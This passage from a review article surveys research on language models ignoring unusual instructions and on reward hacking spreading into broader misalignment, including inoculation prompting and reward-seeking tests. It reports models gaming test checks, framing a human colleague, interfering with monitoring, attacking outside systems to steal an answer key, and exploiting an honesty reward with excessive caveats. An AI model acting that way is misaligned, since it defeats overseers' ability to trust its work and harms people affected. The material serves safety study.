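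In a second pilot, on few-shot learning, undergraduates answered 32 items with the same instruction, and eight of the students were told after each answer whether it was correct as NLI. When the instruction asked about paraphrases, a participant without feedback judged paraphrases, while one with feedback soon worked out that the task was really NLI. Participants had more trouble with the grammar question. One person who received feedback never settled on a single interpretation, while another eventually decided that the question must be whether the statement was true given the paragraph.

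These results come from only one or two people per instruction, so they are little more than anecdotes, but they suggest that people also abandon a misleading instruction when the labels contradict it. That weakens the few-shot evidence from 2022. Webson and colleagues conclude that instruction-tuned models largely resemble people in the few-shot setting and fall short of them in the zero-shot setting. The argument that models don't understand their prompts therefore now depends mostly on tests without examples.

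### Instructions that go against habit

More recent studies have kept the central idea of the rabbit item, which is to ask for something that conflicts with the usual response. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, told five Qwen3.5 models to choose a wrong option in a multiple-choice test, report the opposite of a text's sentiment, or double the answer to a sum. Their main measure is

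*failure rate* = P(usual answer despite the unusual instruction | correct answer with the ordinary instruction)

Counting only questions that the model can answer largely removes the problem of competence in the underlying task. On a reading test for middle-school pupils, the failure rate was 96% for the model with 0.8 billion parameters, 81% at 4 billion, 25% at 9 billion and 4% at 27 billion. The trend was similar elsewhere, with exceptions such as one set of arithmetic problems, where the failure rate rose from 5% at 9 billion parameters to 18% at 27 billion. Wording mattered a lot for the middle sizes. On financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model's failure rate had a standard deviation of 47 percentage points across three versions of the same instruction.

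*CogBattery* (2026) compares models with people on psychology's Stroop task, which involves naming the colour a word is shown in when the word itself may name a different colour. When word and colour conflicted, accuracy fell from 93% to 56% for models and from 98% to 93% for people. This gap between models and people was much smaller for the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, and only four of them showed it. Model size seems to explain much of the difference in both studies.

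The evidence on whether reasoning before answering helps is mixed. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,012 questions that go against the conventions of training data, such as requests for deliberate typing errors or for exactly five correct answers out of ten. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at about 76%. The reasoning version of Qwen3's 235-billion-parameter model scored 54% in English, and the version without reasoning scored 40%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reasoning gives a model the chance to revise its habitual answer.

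In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite when they altered well-known puzzles and mathematics problems. One puzzle is based on Fibonacci's breeding rabbits, except that the first pair is permanently infertile, so the number of rabbits never changes. A reasoning model treated the infertility as temporary and produced the familiar Fibonacci sequence. On the altered puzzles, Qwen3's 235-billion-parameter model was right 65% of the time without reasoning and 38% with it. Most of the other models also did worse with reasoning, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did about equally well either way.

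These findings may be compatible. Reasoning could help a model carry out an explicit request for something odd, but also give it more opportunity to explain away an odd fact in the question. One result from Zhang and colleagues' own test fits this explanation. A category of the test contains flawed questions, such as a multiple-choice sum whose correct answer, 1,520, is not among the options, and a good response points out the flaw. On these questions, the reasoning version of the large Qwen3 model scored 6% in English, while the non-reasoning version scored 35%.

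Those models are now more than a year old. Yang, Gun and colleagues (2026), in *MultiVerse*, tested twelve newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra, as agents that operate simulated versions of services such as Gmail and Slack. Some tasks came with extra rules about how to do the work. In one, the agent has to rearrange a family dinner by email, then send a text message, and sign both "Love, Clara". In 30.6% of failed attempts at tasks with such rules, the agent got the result right but broke a rule.

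The task builders added instructions to make a capable model fail, so that figure doesn't measure how often agents break rules in ordinary use. Comparing kinds of rule is more informative. GPT-6 Astra violated only 1.1% of the requirements about when to ask the user and when to go ahead. On rules about procedure, such as avoiding redundant steps, even the most compliant model, GLM 5.2, violated 10%.

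## How reward hacking can lead to wider misalignment

### Reward hacking and emergent misalignment

A model may also depart from the intended task because doing so earned high scores in training. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat attempts that score well, including those that exploit a flaw in the scoring. Reward hacking means earning a high score through such a flaw without doing the intended task.

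Suppose a model has to write a function that adds up a list of numbers, and the only test checks that 1, 2 and 3 give 6. A function that returns 6 for every list passes. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) studied hacks of this kind in short Python problems, running each function on the visible test and two hidden ones. They counted code as correct if it passed all three tests, and as a hack if it passed the visible test but failed the others. Ordinary errors usually fail the visible test too, so training doesn't reward them, but an honest bug that happened to pass it and fail the hidden tests would be counted as a hack.

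Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. In the standard example, summarised in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws, and the models then gave harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. This differs from misuse, in which a model does harm because a user asks for it. Researchers don't always measure the two separately. For example, two of the ten components of the misalignment score in *Shallow Beliefs* concern cooperation with harmful instructions.

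Webson co-wrote, with 21 others, the November 2025 paper in which Anthropic connected reward hacking to wider misalignment. The paper found that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also became misaligned in other settings, and that some changes to training reduced this. The author list doesn't show what Webson contributed.

### A test outside production training

Outsiders cannot repeat Anthropic's experiment exactly, because its training environments and Claude's weights are private. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK government's AI Security Institute, rebuilt it with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion. The tasks were hard competitive-programming problems, and the test system had three flaws that let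 a program pass without solving the problem.

In some runs, the prompt described the flaws and told the model not to use them. In others, the model first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the flaws, such as invented news articles and blog posts. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the models for passing the tests. When the prompt described the flaws, all four models learned to hack under most training settings. With the documents alone, the two Olmo models learned to hack, but the two GPT-OSS models did not.

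The table gives the percentage of misaligned responses on three tests. The rows with hints show some of the most misaligned runs. In the last test, the model works as a trading assistant and can gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking financial rules.

| Model after learning to hack | Betley's questions | Questions about alignment | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, hints | 2.1 | 3.0 | 18 |
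| Olmo 32B, hints | 1.2 | 3.0 | 27 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, hints | 1.3 | 1.0 | 4 |
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 1 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 65 |
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 2 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 39 |
| Olmo 32B, documents, run 1 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 25 |
| Olmo 32B, documents, run 2 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 15 |

The study reproduced the hacking but only part of the misalignment. The framing scenario accounts for most of the increase, although most models also did worse on a test of interference with monitoring. Even the 65% figure is hard to interpret, because a comparison model trained the same way with the flaws disabled also became more misaligned. The largest model hardly changed in the runs with hints, and it became less misaligned than before when the researchers accidentally combined hints and documents.

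Golechha and colleagues also replaced Anthropic's graders with a stricter one, because the originals tended to mark confused or garbled answers from small models as misaligned. This was sensible, but their rates are therefore not comparable with Anthropic's. They also fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter Olmo directly on insecure code, as Betley had done with other models, and its overall misalignment score rose by only about 4 percentage points. The weak results may therefore have as much to do with these models as with reinforcement learning. The researchers also suggest that the results may be weak because three flaws are easy to memorise, or because Anthropic's private training differs in some way that matters.

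### Inoculation prompting

One way to limit the spread is to ask the model for the bad behaviour during training. Two teams developed this idea separately in 2025 and published papers with the same main title, which a member of one team had suggested to the other.

1. The developer identifies an unwanted behaviour in the training examples, such as code that only passes the visible test.
2. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that requests it, for example "Your code should only work on the provided test case".
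3. The model trains on the altered prompts with the original responses.
4. The developer leaves the instruction out when the model is in use.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) showed the effect with a harmless trait. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions, half with answers in Spanish and half with answers in French. On other kinds of question, the model then used Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish half of the training data, the model reliably answered in French. Inoculating the French half had the opposite effect.

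They then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the prompts in three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. Broad misalignment fell substantially in all three cases, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour. Wichers and colleagues tried to prevent the narrow behaviour itself. With two of their four inoculation prompts, a model trained only on hacks produced more correct code than it had before training.

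The proposed explanation is that training changes a model more when a response is surprising. If the prompt already asks for Spanish, a Spanish answer is less surprising, so training pushes the model less towards using Spanish everywhere. In support of this, Tan and colleagues found that an inoculation prompt based on an invented fact worked only after they had taught the model that fact. A placebo prompt, worded much like a working one but without mentioning the unwanted trait, had no effect. The meaning of the prompt matters here, whereas it often made little difference in Webson and Pavlick's few-shot experiments.

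Wichers and colleagues found that prompts that brought out more of the bad behaviour before training tended to inoculate better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four cases. In a fifth case, none of the prompts made the untrained model hack, yet they still reduced hacking after training. This result fits the explanation poorly but doesn't refute it, since a prompt could make a hack less surprising without making it likely enough to appear.

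The method requires developers to know the unwanted behaviour in advance, and small changes in wording can matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better against flattery than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation prompts often failed to bring out the harmful behaviour, perhaps because the models refused.

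Some prompts can also still bring out the bad behaviour after inoculation. Tan and colleagues produced broad misalignment in inoculated models with the prompt "You write insecure code", and they did not know why. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation made the model more likely to misbehave when asked to. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns more generally that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment until some feature of the context triggers it.

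Both original studies trained models on fixed examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, so an instruction to hack can also speed up the hacking. Evidence from reinforcement learning is mixed. Golechha and colleagues tried six prompt variants on the smallest Olmo model, with one run each, and found that inoculation prompts led to the most misalignment on two tests. Jose and Stastny found a much clearer benefit from inoculation in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with five runs per condition. Their models that learned to hack without inoculation had misalignment scores of 0.25 to 0.36, while the inoculated ones scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

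### Why a narrow fault might spread

Golechha and colleagues suggest one explanation, which is that training may change the character a model takes on, from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model". One of Tan and colleagues' datasets contained only harmless, eccentric tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it still caused some misalignment. The prompt about a malicious assistant reduced the misalignment there too, so the model may have been treating odd taste as a sign of bad character.

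Jose and Stastny put more weight on associations from pretraining, where text about reward hacking often links it with misaligned AI. They tried to break this link by training their Llama model on about 56,000 documents that presented hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged, but after it learned to hack it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than every run without the documents. Creating a new association was easier. After training on 19,000 documents that linked reward hackers with consequentialism, the view that outcomes decide what is right, a model that learned to hack gave more consequentialist answers. The study covers only one model and one set of tasks, and training on far more documents might have broken the original link.

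A third possibility is that the model learns to pursue whatever gets a high score. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, distinguish this reward-seeking from reward hacking, since a model can repeat a memorised trick without any regard to how its work is graded. To measure it, they trained two copies of a model on documents with opposite claims. One copy learned that the grader prefers a certain coding style and that another authority, such as the user, dislikes it. The other copy learned the reverse. Then

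*grader gap* = rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate of the style when the other authority prefers it

A large positive gap means the model sides with the grader. For GPT-OSS-120B, the gap on one coding style rose from 33 percentage points before reward-hacking training to 86 after.

These explanations make different predictions. If training has changed a model's character, it should misbehave in ordinary conversation too, but a reward-seeker should misbehave mainly when it can gain a score. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) found that a large Claude model, which Anthropic deliberately trained on hackable tasks, behaved like a reward-seeker. In simulations, it attacked outside computer systems to steal an answer key, but it appeared aligned in tests without a clear grader. The framing results from the UK study fit the reward-seeking explanation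 less well, because that scenario offers influence and trading returns instead of a grade.

### Are the experiments too artificial?

Most of these experiments make cheating unusually likely. The UK researchers told their models about the flaws, and Jose and Stastny altered the tests in their 103 coding problems so that a correct solution would fail. Real training favors cheating less, so the results might be weak evidence about it. Failed attempts may also be missing from the literature. A commenter on one of the studies said that several groups had tried to produce emergent misalignment this way, failed and published nothing.

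That study, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026), removed the hints, so Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B had to discover flaws for themselves in a varied set of coding tasks. Both became frequent hackers, and the habit carried over to some new tasks, but they showed almost no sign of broader misalignment. Telling the models that hacking was a clear sign of a broken, misaligned model, and then rewarding them when they hacked anyway, did not produce broader misalignment either. Both models do become misaligned after fine-tuning on bad examples, so they aren't immune. Yudelson and Ivanov think their models learned a collection of tricks without a general disposition, but concede their training may have been too weak.

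Anthropic answered the objection by using its own training tasks. Qi and colleagues studied a model trained on 80 real environments, the task-and-scoring setups used in reinforcement learning, all of which had proved hackable in earlier training or in review. Before this training, the same model never made unauthorised attacks in the simulations. Using real environments addresses the complaint that the tasks are invented, but not the complaint about how often hackable ones occur in normal training. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a review that spring flagged just over 10% of the environments in its normal mix, and some of those were only broken or misconfigured. Qi and colleagues defend training on hackable environments alone as a plausible picture of training without the company's usual checks.

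### How developers now see the problem

By August 2026, Anthropic considered flawed training environments "disproportionately large contributors" to misaligned behaviour, though not the only cause. The problem had already arisen in ordinary training that February, when Anthropic discarded three days of work on its Mythos Preview model after the model began writing notes to a nonexistent reviewer and adding excessive caveats to exploit a reward for honesty. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system. Even so, its staff sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors.

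The company also suspected that such flaws had contributed to incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. A later Anthropic assessment gives that suspicion only limited support. It traced part of the problem to biased reasoning, in which the models explained away evidence that the systems were real, but found no single root cause. The bias did not increase during reinforcement learning, which suggests that the environments were not directly rewarding it.

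Anthropic says that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models improve. Qi and colleagues say the industry has no general solution. They recommend checking environments and using inoculation prompting for the hacks that get through. Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, expect reward-seeking to grow as companies do more reinforcement learning. They want developers to test for it during training, because a model that pursues high scores may also do well on alignment tests before release.
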